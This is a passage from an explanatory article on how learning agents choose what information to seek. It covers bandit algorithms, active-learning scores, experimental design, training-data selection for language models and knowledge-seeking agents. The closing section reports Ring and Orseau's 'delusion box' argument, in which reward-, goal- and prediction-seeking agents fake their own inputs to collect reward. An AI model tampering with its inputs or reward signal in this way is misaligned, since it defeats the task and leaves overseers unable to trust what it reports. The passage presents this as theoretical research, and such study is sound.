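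As with the bridge reports, surprising information matters here only if it bears on the decision. Russo and Van Roy imagine a military outpost that has everything from weather readings to intercepted messages. It needs to send its commanders only "surprising revelations that are important to reaching a satisfactory decision".

### How the agent sets its own target

Arumugam and Van Roy's algorithm, BLASTS, looks for the target action that minimises

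I(W; Ã) + β × E[(r(A*) − r(Ã))²]

The first term counts the bits the agent would need. The second is a penalty for lost reward, which uses squared regret so that large mistakes count for more. The designer chooses β, which sets how many bits are worth acquiring to avoid one unit of squared regret. On each turn, the agent goes through these steps:

1. It draws a sample of possible environments from its current beliefs.
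2. It calculates the squared regret of every action in each of them.
3. It gives every action an equal probability of being the target in each environment. It then averages these probabilities over the environments to get each action's overall popularity q(a), and resets the probability of each action in each environment in proportion to q(a) × exp(−β × squared regret). It repeats this until the numbers settle.
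4. It picks one of the sampled environments at random, draws an action from the target probabilities for that environment, and takes it.
5. It updates its beliefs with the result and starts again.

The third step is a standard method called the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Multiplying by q(a) favours actions that are good enough in many environments. If one action is good enough in all of them, the agent doesn't need to find out which environment it is in.

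When β is very large, the agent accepts only the best action and behaves like Thompson sampling. For the driver, a β of 1 bit per squared point is already enough to make the target almost always the better route. At 0.1, the target uses only 0.115 bits and picks the long route only 47% of the time when the bridge is closed. Below about 0.07, the ideal target is to take the short route whether or not the bridge is open, which requires no learning. As β approaches zero, lost reward hardly counts, and the algorithm chooses almost at random because it starts from equal probabilities.

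Arumugam and Van Roy tested BLASTS on bandits with 50 and 250 arms. Some arms gave rewards of either 0 or 1, and others gave rewards that followed a bell curve around an average. The averages were equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. They ran each test with 10 random seeds and drew 64 possible environments per turn. With a low β, the agent settled for an arm that was good but not the best. With a range of higher values, it found the best arm more efficiently than Thompson sampling.

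An agent can find the best arm faster by learning a target that tolerates some error. If the tolerated error is smaller than the gap between the two best arms, the agent must still end up at the best one, but until then its target is easier to learn.

The designers built this trade-off into the agent, so the tests do not show that a system trained only on its task would learn to ignore what it doesn't need.

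### Paying for information by the bit

The rate-distortion function counts every bit as equally costly, but a learner may have to give up much more reward for some bits than for others. Thompson sampling ignores this difference too, since it never takes an action that it knows is not the best, however much it could learn from it. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, proposed choosing actions by their price per bit. On each turn, the agent picks the action, or random mix of actions, with the lowest information ratio:

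information ratio = (expected regret on this turn)² / (information gain about the best action)

Suppose one of 100 levers pays 1 point per pull and the other 99 pay nothing. An extra lever pays 1/(2n) points, where n is the number of the good lever. The extra lever never pays the most, so Thompson sampling never pulls it, and pulls 49.5 bad levers on average before finding the good one. But one pull of the extra lever reveals n. An information-directed agent chooses the lever with the lowest ratio of squared expected regret to information gained. The extra lever has an expected regret of 0.97 and provides 6.64 bits, so its ratio is 0.14. An ordinary lever has an expected regret of 0.99 and provides 0.08 bits, so its ratio is about 12. The agent therefore pulls the extra lever once and the good lever from then on.

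The ratio counts only information about which action is best, and another of Russo and Van Roy's examples shows why. A website sells 1,000 products and can display as many as it likes. A customer picks their favourite of the products on display, and the site earns 1 point if that is their favourite of all 1,000, 1/2 if it is their second favourite, 1/3 if it is their third, and so on. Displaying everything is always best, so the site has nothing to learn about which action to take.

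Now suppose the site's software also values each nat of information about the customer's full ranking at 0.2 points. It displays every product once, which reveals the customer's favourite. Then it hides the favourite to find out which product comes second, hides both to find the third, and continues like this for 852 visits. It loses about 846 points to learn a ranking it has no use for. An information-directed agent would display every product on every visit.

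Russo and Van Roy also compare their method with an agent that values each observation by how much it would improve the next decision. Suppose a familiar arm gives 1 point half the time. A new arm gives 1 point either three-quarters or one-quarter of the time, and the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the higher rate is the true one. One success would raise the new arm's expected reward only to 0.46 points, so the agent would still choose the familiar arm. It therefore values a trial of the new arm at zero and never makes one, even with a million turns left. The driver would make the same mistake by turning down two weak bridge reports because neither is useful alone. An information-directed agent sometimes tries the new arm, because it learns something from each trial about which arm is better.

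The information ratio still covers only the next step. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) describes an arm that reveals the best option after two pulls but provides no information after one, so a method that scores only the next observation can miss it. Looking further ahead would solve this, but *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (2025) explains that calculating the optimal policy is generally infeasible because there are too many possible situations.

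### Joining the two methods

BLASTS chooses a sensible target but uses Thompson sampling to learn about it. Later in 2021, Arumugam and Van Roy replaced Thompson sampling with information-directed sampling in *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn*. Their new method, BLAIDS, calculates a target in the same way, then measures both regret and information gain relative to that target instead of the best action. The agent therefore doesn't explore to gain information that it has already decided not to learn.

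This also helps with the earlier train example, where the doors offered more information than the strike but mattered far less. Suppose the agent will acquire half a bit to avoid one point of unsquared regret. Its target then includes all 0.47 bits about the strike but only 0.02 of the 1 bit about the doors.

The experiments used 50 arms, the same two kinds of reward and 10 trials. The advantage of BLAIDS over BLASTS grew as β increased. BLAIDS did slightly better than ordinary information-directed sampling when rewards were 0 or 1, and no better when they followed a bell curve. Most of its advantage over BLASTS in these small problems therefore seems to come from its better way of exploring. In a separate comparison, the calculated targets gave a much better trade-off between bits and lost reward than a rule that takes the first arm within a fixed distance of the best.

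### Larger environments

In a bandit problem, an action affects only the next payoff. In most real tasks it also affects what the agent can do later, so the learning target has to be a whole plan or a model of the environment. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam et al., 2022) reviews theoretical work in which the agent learns a simplified model that leaves out details with little effect on reward. A robot, for example, might never need a near-perfect grasp of physics. Under this theory, the agent's regret is at most the sum of two terms, one that grows with the number of bits in the simplified model and one that grows with the model's errors.

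Some environments always have more that is worth learning. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (Zhu and Van Roy, 2026) describes one that amounts to an endless row of switches. The agent can turn on as many as it likes, and each adds or subtracts a fixed number of points. Across switches, these amounts average −1 with a standard deviation of 1. An agent using Thompson sampling makes a random guess at the value of every switch and turns on those with positive guesses. About 16% of the switches it knows nothing about will get positive guesses by chance, and it loses 1 point on average for each of these. Because the row is endless, its expected loss has no limit.

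An agent that considers only the first 100 switches avoids this problem but eventually stops improving. Zhu and Van Roy prove that an agent can keep improving if it learns about a few switches first and gradually adds more. At any time it ignores nearly all of the row, but it eventually considers every switch. The designer has to supply the schedule for adding switches.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses information-directed exploration to train a language model with 9 billion parameters from raters' choices between two answers. For each prompt, the model writes 16 answers, and 100 small networks predict which answer in each pair a rater would prefer. The system then shows raters the pair on which the predictions vary most. The predictions varied little for the pair "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and the model would have learned almost nothing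 from a rater's choice between them.

With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched a standard one that used 200,000. The researchers extrapolate that the advantage would reach a factor of 1,000 at a million choices. A larger model trained on human feedback made the choices in place of human raters. Some of the gain came from updating the model being trained as the data arrived.

These two studies apply parts of the 2021 work to much larger problems, but neither has an agent that calculates its own trade-off between bits and reward.

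### Who sets the trade-off, and what if the agent is wrong?

How well an agent chooses what not to learn depends on the assumptions behind that choice. In BLASTS and BLAIDS, the designer normally sets β, and a value that is too low can make the agent settle permanently on an inferior arm. Arumugam and Van Roy also tried setting β on each turn to one divided by the lowest available information ratio, so that the agent aims for a better arm when it can gain information with little loss of reward. This worked best in the second paper's tests, but they say it is unclear when this scaling is correct.

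The agent's initial beliefs also have to be roughly right. Arumugam and Van Roy point out that the spread of payoffs their agents expected matched the true spread. If no restaurant in the city were worth more than 0.8, an agent that held out for 0.9 would search for all 100 days and earn about 40 points. An agent can also be wrong about what it ignores, and that mistake is harder to correct because the agent collects no data that would reveal it. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) studies how Thompson sampling behaves in the long run when every model the agent considers may be false. An example is a firm that misunderstands demand while it experiments with prices.

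Future changes in the environment also affect what an agent can safely ignore. *Future Information-Directed Sampling for Bayesian Nonstationary Bandits* (2026) gives an example in which one arm is never the best at present, but its payoff reveals which arm will be best later. Ordinary information-directed sampling neglects that arm because it accounts only for information about which arm is best now. In another example, the environment is drawn afresh on every turn, so nothing the agent observes can help it later, and the best policy is not to explore at all.

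## Choosing which examples to label and which experiments to run

A bandit agent gets its data as a by-product of acting, but in many other settings someone has to pay for each label or measurement. A doctor must say what an X-ray shows before a classifier can learn from it, and every blood sample adds to the cost of a drug trial. Researchers have therefore defined explicit scores for deciding which label or measurement to buy next.

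### Two scores for choosing labels

Unlabelled pictures are usually cheap, and labels are expensive because people have to provide them. Active learning tries to get a good model from few labels by repeating three steps:

1. The system scores every unlabelled example in a pool. The score, called an acquisition function, estimates how useful that example's label would be.
2. The system picks the example with the highest score, and a person labels it.
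3. The system adds the labelled example to its training data and retrains the model.

The simplest score is the entropy of the label, which has the same weakness as rewarding an agent for watching television static. A popular alternative is BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. It measures the information gain about the model's parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts:

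BALD(x) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | x, y)] = H(y | x) − E[H(y | x, θ)]

Here x is the candidate and y is its unknown label. The first form is Lindley's measure with the parameters as the unknown quantity. The second form is easier to calculate and gives the same number, which is the reducible part of the uncertainty about the label. A candidate scores highly when different plausible settings of the parameters make confident predictions that disagree.

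Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, point out that most users of a model care about its predictions, and about its parameters only as a means to them. They propose the expected predictive information gain, or EPIG:

EPIG(x) = E[H(y\* | x\*) − H(y\* | x\*, x, y)]

In this formula, x\* is a random example of the kind the model will be used on, and y\* is its label. EPIG is the average number of bits that the candidate's label would provide about y\*. To calculate it, someone has to supply the distribution that x\* is drawn from, called the target distribution.

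Suppose an app has to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, and can get a label for one of three photos. The first shows a local species that makes up half of what users photograph, and the model is 80% sure that it is edible. The second shows a tropical species that no user will ever meet, and the model has no idea about it. The third is so blurred that the labeller would have to guess at random. If one species tells the model nothing about another, the scores in bits are:

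| Photo | Entropy of the label | BALD | EPIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local species | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Tropical species | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blurred photo | 1 | 0 | 0 |

BALD correctly rejects the blurred photo but ranks the tropical mushroom first. Only EPIG ranks the local species first, because it accounts for what users photograph.

### Unlimited information, none of it useful

Bickford Smith and colleagues give an example in which the two scores diverge completely. A model has to predict the height of an unknown curve at points between 0 and 1, but it can measure the curve anywhere on an infinite line. Each measurement has a random error with the same variance as the model's initial prediction of the height. The curve is smooth, so nearby heights are similar. The correlation between heights a distance d apart is exp(−d²), which is 0.78 at half a unit, 0.02 at two units and practically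 zero at ten.

A measurement far from any other gives ½ log₂ 2, or half a bit, of information about the curve. Suppose the model takes M measurements, at M, 2M and so on up to M². With M = 10, the measurements at 10, 20 and so on up to 100 together give roughly 5 bits of information about the curve, but less than 10⁻⁷⁰ bits about its height at any point between 0 and 1. A single measurement at 0.5 would give half a bit about the curve, but at least 0.26 bits about its height at every point in that interval.

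As M grows, the BALD score of the whole set grows without limit, approaching M/2 bits, while the information about the wanted prediction falls to zero. The distant parts of the curve are perfectly learnable, like the nature documentaries on the curious agent's television, so none of this is due to noise.

A system that used BALD to choose measurements one at a time would also move away from the interval. After it measured once at 0.5, a second measurement there would score 0.29 bits, while a measurement far away would still score 0.5 bits.

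### Large pools and irrelevant digits

The same thing happens in practice when the pool is large. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested a model that sorted points on a plane into two classes. The pool contained 100,000 unlabelled points, most near the centre and a few far out, and the system could use 50 labels. They ran the test 100 times each with BALD, EPIG and random choice. BALD did much worse than random choice because it kept choosing points at the extreme edges. EPIG did much better than BALD.

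Enlarging the pool made BALD's results worse. The extra points came from the same distribution as the rest, but a larger pool contains more extreme points, and BALD favours them. The system can pass over bad candidates only if its score ranks them low. Bickford Smith and colleagues also cite a study by Karamcheti and colleagues of models that answer questions about images, in which BALD failed to beat random choice until the researchers had removed a substantial amount of the pool.

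Another test, Redundant MNIST, used a standard collection of handwritten digits. The model had to tell 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits in equal numbers. Any other digit selected for labelling was labelled "neither". EPIG beat BALD and random choice on this task and on two other versions of the digit data, and its lead over BALD was largest on Redundant MNIST.

EPIG also did well when the researchers used random examples from the pool as its target, without specifying which digits mattered. Its advantage therefore does not depend entirely on knowing the task, and some of it probably comes from learning about typical pictures instead of odd ones.

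An unusual picture may share features with the pictures the model needs to classify, so its label can help the model predict theirs. Discarding rare examples beforehand would therefore not always work.

### Mislabelled pictures and white noise

In an earlier paper, *Prioritized training on points that are learnable*, Mindermann, Razzak and colleagues (2021) studied a related problem, in which the labels are already available and the aim is to save computing power by training on only some of the examples. They tested the common rule of training on the examples with the highest loss. The loss here is the surprisal of the given label, so this rule selects by surprise in the strict sense.

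Researchers gave random labels to 10% of the examples in three image datasets. The selection rule then picked mostly mislabelled examples, and the model became much less accurate than one trained on randomly selected examples. Preferring examples with little noise didn't beat random selection either, because many of those examples were so easy that the model learned nothing from them.

In a further test, 20% of the training pictures were white noise. After a warm-up period, white noise made up about 20% of what BALD selected, a larger share than Mindermann and colleagues' own method selected. Random selection would also have picked about 20%, so BALD failed to avoid the useless pictures but showed no preference for them, although this result is sometimes cited as evidence that it is drawn to noise. The large-pool test is better evidence that BALD can prefer useless pictures.

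Their own score is

reducible loss = loss of the current model − loss of a model trained on separate examples of the task

An example that the current model has already learned scores low because the first term is small. A mislabelled example scores low because both terms are large. An example that has little to do with the task should score low for the same reason, since the second model has learned only from the task. Curiosity-Critic's reward has a similar form but does not depend on a task.

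### From bits to losses

EPIG still counts all bits about the target predictions equally. For the mushroom app, a bit that prevents a poisoning is worth far more than one that prevents a wasted mushroom. Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth (2026), in *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning*, therefore replace entropy with the lowest expected loss that the model could achieve with its present knowledge:

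uncertainty = min over a of E[loss(z, a)]

Here z is the unknown truth and a is the prediction or action. The system picks the data that lowers this quantity most on average. That average reduction is Howard's value of information, with losses in place of utilities.

Choosing the most useful example or experiment is hard to compute, because the system would have to find the best action again for every candidate and every result it might produce. Huang and colleagues prove that a formula can replace this search for a large family of losses called weighted Bregman divergences, which includes squared error. For these losses, the best action is always some kind of average of the possible truths.

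In protein design, errors can matter more for some values than others, since a designer may care most about proteins that bind strongly. Suppose protein A has a binding strength of 1 or 3 and protein B has a strength of 9 or 10, with even odds in both cases. A perfect test of either protein gives 1 bit of information. Under squared error, testing A lowers the expected loss by 1, while testing B lowers it by only 0.25. If errors about strong binders count ten times as much, testing B lowers the expected loss by 2.5 and becomes the better choice.

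In experiments on numerical prediction and classification with several losses, the scores that matched the loss led to lower test losses than existing methods did.

### Measurements that support a decision

Scientific experiments raise the same problem, usually with fewer and more expensive measurements. Information gain is a sensible way to score experiments when the aim is knowledge. Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026), in *Active Inference with People*, used it to choose test questions for estimating people's ability, and needed 30–40% fewer questions than a fixed test.

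Many experiments instead support a later decision. Go, Qian and Yoon (2026), in *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty*, propose a method called GoBOED, which scores a measurement by that decision. For each possible measurement, the method simulates the results it might give. After each simulated result, it updates its beliefs about the unknown parameters and finds the cheapest decision that is still safe enough. The score is the average cost:

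score(measurement) = E[lowest cost of a safe decision after seeing the result]

"Safe enough" can mean, for example, that a requirement holds with 90% probability. A decision maker who knows little must accept a wide safety margin, so a measurement is useful if it allows a narrower one.

GoBOED improves a measurement in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the expected cost. Suppose the safety requirements depend only on certain combinations of the parameters, so that nothing else about the parameters affects the decision. The paper's Theorem 1 shows that reducing uncertainty about anything outside those combinations then contributes nothing to these steps, however large the information gain.

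In a simple test, a sensor had to locate a source on a plane, but only the source's vertical position mattered. Information gain was highest with the sensor at the centre, while the decision score was nearly as good anywhere along a wide horizontal band.

The theorem follows closely from its assumptions, because a requirement that does not depend on a parameter gives no reason to measure that parameter. It resembles the d-separation criterion in this respect. The proof covers only linear combinations of parameters and assumes the decision problem is convex, which roughly means it has no misleading local optima.

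Go and colleagues then simulated two practical cases. In the first, a health authority counts the infected people on one of the first 15 days of an epidemic and then sets quarantine rates. It wants the rates with the lowest economic cost that give the outbreak a 90% chance of shrinking. It does not know how fast people with and without symptoms infect others or recover. Counting on day 5 gives the highest information gain about these infection and recovery rates, but counting between about day 7 and day 11 gives the lowest expected cost.

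In the second case, a doctor takes one blood sample within 24 hours and then chooses the smallest dose that is effective and unlikely to be toxic. Information gain is highest at hour 17, but GoBOED selects hour 22. The choice between them makes little difference, because the quantity GoBOED minimizes is close to its lowest from about hour 15 to hour 23, and a sample at hour 22 is about as informative as one at hour 17.

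The two scores nearly agree in this case, probably because the model has only three unknown parameters, all of which affect the safe dose. An information-gain score has little irrelevant information to collect here, unlike in a pool of 100,000 points. The cost estimates are also approximate. When no quarantine rate or dose could meet the requirement, the simulation used the average cost from cases where one could, so it didn't count the harm of failure.

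Other scores combine information with reward. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Curiosity*, choose the query that maximises

β × (information gain about a task-relevant quantity) − expected regret

For example, a robot may need to map a chemical plume so that a response team goes to the right place. In such monitoring tasks, the method lowered the risk of a bad decision by up to 39% compared with greedy sampling. In a drug search, it found an average of 9.75 new families of active molecules, compared with 2 for a greedy search.

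### When someone else makes the decision

All of these scores assume that whoever collects the data will also make the best use of it. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) drops this assumption. In its usage-aware design, a person or system chooses the experiments, but someone else acts on the results by a fixed rule. For instance, a regulator may apply a standard test to the results of a drug trial. The score is the experimenter's expected loss when the decision follows that rule.

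Free data can do harm if the person using it is overcautious. Suppose an employer is deciding whether to send a driver report D on the bridge, which is right 80% of the time. The driver takes the short route only if at least 80% sure that the bridge is open. Without a report, the driver is 90% sure, takes the short route and gets 9 points on average. A "closed" report, which arrives 26% of the time, lowers the driver's confidence to 69%, so the driver takes the long route and gets 6. With report D, the average is 0.26 × 6 + 0.74 × 9.73 = 8.76, which is 0.24 points lower than with no report. A perfect report would still raise the average by 0.6.

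This does not contradict Good's theorem or Blackwell's, because both assume that the decision maker chooses the best action for its beliefs. Iqbal and Rainforth find that, for a rule that depends only on the decision maker's beliefs, more informative data never hurts if and only if the expected loss under the rule is a concave function of those beliefs. Concavity means that splitting one belief into several more precise ones can never raise the average loss. The cautious driver's rule does not meet this condition, because the expected loss jumps by 2 points as confidence falls below 80%. No score that measures only uncertainty, including information gain, can rank experiments correctly for every rule that depends only on beliefs.

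One test involves a manufacturer and a sceptical consumer. The manufacturer can inspect a batch of goods, divided into 16 zones, up to 30 times, and every inspection destroys some of the goods. The consumer suspects four of the zones and will accept the batch only if at least 80% sure that it is good. A policy trained with the consumer's rule made 96% of its first five inspections in those four zones, compared with 15% for a policy trained as if the manufacturer would make the decision.

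The second policy stopped once the evidence was enough for the manufacturer, and the consumer then accepted fewer than 1% of lots. Its average loss was 0.648, worse than the 0.524 from random inspections. When it had to use all 30 inspections, its loss fell to 0.414, still higher than the 0.265 for the policy trained with the consumer's rule. A policy trained for information gain had a loss of 0.432.

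In a simulated drug trial, the regulator's test was fixed in advance. The best one-stage design for an ideal decision maker was to run no trial, which was worth nothing under the regulator's test. A two-stage design trained for that test was worth about €58 million.

### Choosing training text for a language model

Developers of language models also have to select data, often from millions of examples. They can select it by perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. Perplexity equals 2 to the power of the average surprisal per token (a word or part of a word). Developers can also choose examples that should help with a particular task.

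Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, compared these approaches on Llama 2 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. They chose 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks, trained a model on them and tested it on the task. The methods that targeted a task started from a sample of tens to hundreds of examples of it. A method called LESS estimated how much training on each candidate would help with that sample. Another, RDS+, compared the model's internal representations of each candidate and the sample, and picked the most similar candidates. The average scores over the seven tasks were:

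| How the examples were chosen | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Middling perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Estimated effect on the task (LESS) | 44.2 | Not tested |
| Similarity to the task (RDS+) | 46.4 | 50.5 |

With the larger pool, the model scored 6.1 on school mathematics problems when trained on the most surprising examples, 17.4 when trained on random ones and 33.9 when trained on those most similar to the task.

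Selecting from the larger pool lowered performance with high perplexity and raised it with RDS+. This matches the results for BALD and suggests the same explanation, that a larger pool contains both more useful examples and more strange ones, and the selection score determines which the system finds. LESS needed too much compute to run on the larger pool, so the best result there comes from RDS+, which measures similarity to the task rather than directly estimating an example's effect on it.

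Some of the gain may come from choosing good examples in general. In a second experiment, Ivison and colleagues selected 326,000 examples for all seven tasks at once. RDS+ scored 50.9, compared with 47.5 for a balanced random selection. It scored almost as well, at 50.4, when the selection was guided by Arena Hard, a separate set of user questions, instead of examples of the tasks. With a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a different pool, the Arena Hard version scored 67.3, below the 74.7 for random selection. RDS+ guided by task examples scored 76.1, so its advantage over random selection shrank from 3.4 points to 1.4.

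In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) also found that the advantage of targeted selection is unreliable. They divided candidates into ten bands by similarity to the task and trained a model on 500 examples from each. Closer bands reliably gave a lower loss on the task sample when similarity was measured as in LESS, but not with the measures used by RDS+ and a third method. A lower loss did not always bring a better test score. Random selection often matched or beat popular methods, especially when the model could train on more examples.

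Perplexity has a mixed record too. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found that, for models that write code, perplexity did not identify the examples with the most influence on the target tasks. In *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026), adding perplexity to a method that selects for broad coverage did not noticeably improve results, and made them worse when the training set was small.

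Perplexity has worked better for filtering the general collections of text used in pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training. In *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe its performance there as strong. Their own filter has no target task and uses only how common each document's words are, yet it had the best average over 20 tests. When a model must handle almost anything, removing garbled text may matter more than matching a task. But according to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), selecting documents by their match to test questions can also help at this stage.

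### People wrote the scores

The comparisons are fairly good evidence that relevant data helps with a task more than surprising data does, especially when the pool of data is large and varied. They are much weaker evidence that a trained system would come to prefer relevant data unprompted.

Active learning systems and Pragmatic Curiosity use relevant data because their designers knew what was relevant. In active learning, a separate piece of code written by people scores the candidates, rather than the model being trained. Replacing BALD with EPIG gives the same network different data without changing the network's own tendencies. People also supply the target distribution, the loss or the sample of the task. In Pragmatic Curiosity, the designer decides which quantity the system should learn about, how to value outcomes and how much reward a bit of information is worth.

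One reply is that training for task performance rewards choosing useful data, even if nobody writes a score for relevance. If a system picks its own data and is rewarded only for the final result, choices that bring in useful data will lead to more reward, so training will make them more common.

The sceptical consumer test supports this reply. Iqbal and Rainforth trained the policy by reinforcement learning on the final loss, which counted both wrong decisions and goods destroyed. The policy learned to inspect the four suspect zones first, although they did not reward it for information or tell it to inspect those zones.

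But the conditions were favourable, because the simulator could run the whole process many times and the result arrived after at most 30 inspections. In the nine-room maze, by contrast, the agent with only a task reward never found the goal. For a system that selects training data for a language model, the reward might arrive only after an expensive training run. The reward may not be enough even in a fairly small problem. In a test by Iqbal and Rainforth, the task was to find the best of 16 options with 24 noisy measurements, and neural networks trained on the final loss did worse than a score that people had written.

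Such a policy may also learn only a narrow skill. In another test, policies learned which parts of a blurred digit to measure so that a fixed classifier could recognise it. One classifier had been trained mostly on sharp images of the top half of digits, and the other mostly on sharp images of the bottom half. A policy trained for one classifier did worse with the other. It had learned which data was useful to one classifier, but not how to work out which data would be useful to a new one. Language models that choose their own questions are a better test of that general ability, because they are given tasks for which nobody has trained a separate policy.

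## Agents whose only goal is knowledge

Most of the agents discussed so far needed data as a means to something else. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) describes reward-seeking agents in general this way. Some theorists have studied the opposite case, an agent that wants information for its own sake.

Their proposals modify AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives higher initial probability to those with shorter programs, and updates these probabilities as it makes observations. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No real computer could carry out this calculation exactly.

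### Two ways to reward knowledge

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) proposed an agent that learns and plans like AIXI but has a different utility function. Its goal is to explore its world completely, so it needs no teacher to hand out rewards. The utility function is

u(h) = −ρ(h)

Here h is the history of the agent's actions and observations, and ρ(h) is the probability the agent initially assigned to those observations, given those actions. Less probable histories have higher utility. A variant uses −log ρ(h), the surprisal of the history, as the utility, so its expected utility is the entropy of the agent's future observations. Theorists call both versions entropy-seeking.

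Preferring improbable observations works well in a world without randomness. Suppose the agent thinks eight worlds are equally likely, and that each would produce a fixed observation after a given action. An observation that fits four of the worlds has a utility of −1/2, and one that fits a single world has a utility of −1/8. The less probable observation is better because it rules out seven worlds instead of four. When every possible world is deterministic, all of the entropy in an observation is reducible, so seeking entropy is the same as seeking information, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes.

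Randomness breaks this link. An agent that considers only deterministic worlds has to treat each coin flip as settled in advance. Every flip then rules out half of the remaining possibilities, and the agent never runs out of them. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau said that the 2011 agent could become addicted to noise and stare at an untuned television forever.

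Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, corrected this by rewarding the agent for changes in its beliefs:

u(h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Z is the true environment, so the utility is how much the history h reduces the agent's uncertainty about it. The expected utility is Lindley's information gain, with the whole environment as the unknown quantity. An agent with this utility function is called information-seeking. It has been shown not to count noise as information, and to learn to predict the results of actions it never takes.

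Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011) had asked a similar question, how an agent should act to gain knowledge as fast as possible, and derived an answer for a broad class of environments.

### A fair coin and a bent coin

Suppose an agent can flip one of two coins on each turn. It knows that one is fair. The other is bent, and the agent thinks that its chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The scores in bits, averaged over what the agent may have seen so far, are:

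| Flip of that coin | Entropy, fair coin | Entropy, bent coin | Information gain, fair coin | Information gain, bent coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.279 |
| 2nd | 1 | 0.918 | 0 | 0.197 |
| 101st | 1 | 0.728 | 0 | 0.007 |

The entropy-seeking agent has no preference at first, because heads and tails are equally likely with either coin. If it flips the bent coin and gets heads, it expects heads again with probability 2/3, so another flip of that coin would be less surprising than a flip of the fair one. It therefore flips the bent coin at most once and spends the rest of its time flipping the fair coin, from which it learns nothing.

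With only these two coins to choose from, the information-seeking agent always flips the bent one, because every flip gives it some information about the coin's bias. The gain per flip keeps shrinking but never reaches zero: the first ten flips give 1.23 bits and the first hundred give 2.74. If it found a second bent coin, it would switch to that one and then divide its flips between the two. Orseau similarly expected the 2013 agent to leave a source for a while, explore elsewhere and come back.

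An agent with another objective would stop flipping the bent coin much sooner. Suppose it will earn 1 point for correctly calling one later flip. Without data, it has a 50% chance. One practice flip raises this to 67%, because the agent can call whichever side came up. Even if it knew the bias exactly, its average chance would be only 75%, so no amount of data can raise its expected score by more than 0.25 points. If it loses 0.05 points for each practice flip, the agent flips once and stops.

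### Tests in small worlds

Nobody can run the ideal versions of these agents. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, prove that a program could approximate either one by eventually settling on nearly optimal choices, but there is no general way to tell when it has settled. *QKSA* (2023), which extends the idea to quantum environments, also notes that agents of this family are generally uncomputable.

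In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) ran simplified versions of these agents in a maze of 10 by 10 cells, one of which contained a dispenser that gave a reward three-quarters of the time. In one test, the agents knew everything about the maze except where the dispenser was. Once they found it, its irregular rewards were the only thing they couldn't predict. The entropy-seeking agents stayed there, although the rewards had no value to them. The information-seeking agent had nothing left to learn, so every action was equally good and it wandered at random.

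In another test, the agents also had to learn the layout of the maze and how often any dispenser gave a reward. The information-seeking agent explored considerably more than the others. In one run, it found the dispenser within 36 steps, ignored it, and had seen over 90% of the maze by step 440. It was still learning from cells it had already visited, because each visit improved its estimate of how often they gave a reward.

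As in active learning, people built the preference for information into these agents, so the tests are not evidence about systems trained on other tasks.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, argue that wanting knowledge protects an agent from one kind of self-deception. They imagine a "delusion box" between an agent and the rest of its environment. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, which changes nothing at first but can be programmed by the agent to alter what it observes. The box stands for any shortcut an agent could use to tamper with its own inputs, such as rewiring the hardware that delivers its reward.

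Ring and Orseau consider four agents, three of which use the box:

- A reward-seeking agent sets the box to show the maximum reward at every step. If it would otherwise expect an average reward of 0.5 out of 1, it does this at the latest when it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.
- A goal-seeking agent has a goal defined by what it observes, and in their model each step of delay halves the value of success. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking it takes one, a 1 in 512 chance that the box exists is enough. A driver whose goal was to see the town would set the box to show it the town.
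- A prediction-seeking agent earns utility for each correct prediction. It sets the box to show a simple sequence, such as endless zeros, and is never wrong again.

The fourth is Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent. It could also make the box show anything it liked, but it would learn nothing because it would know in advance what it was going to see. The box would also hide the rest of the world, which the agent could still learn from. The agent might try the box to find out what it does, but would not keep using it. Ring and Orseau argue for this but do not fully prove it. Their argument is about an agent that plans with full knowledge of its environment, and they expect similar behavior from one that is still learning about its environment.

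They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. In the interview, Orseau said, with some hesitation, that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function that an agent cannot satisfy by faking its inputs.

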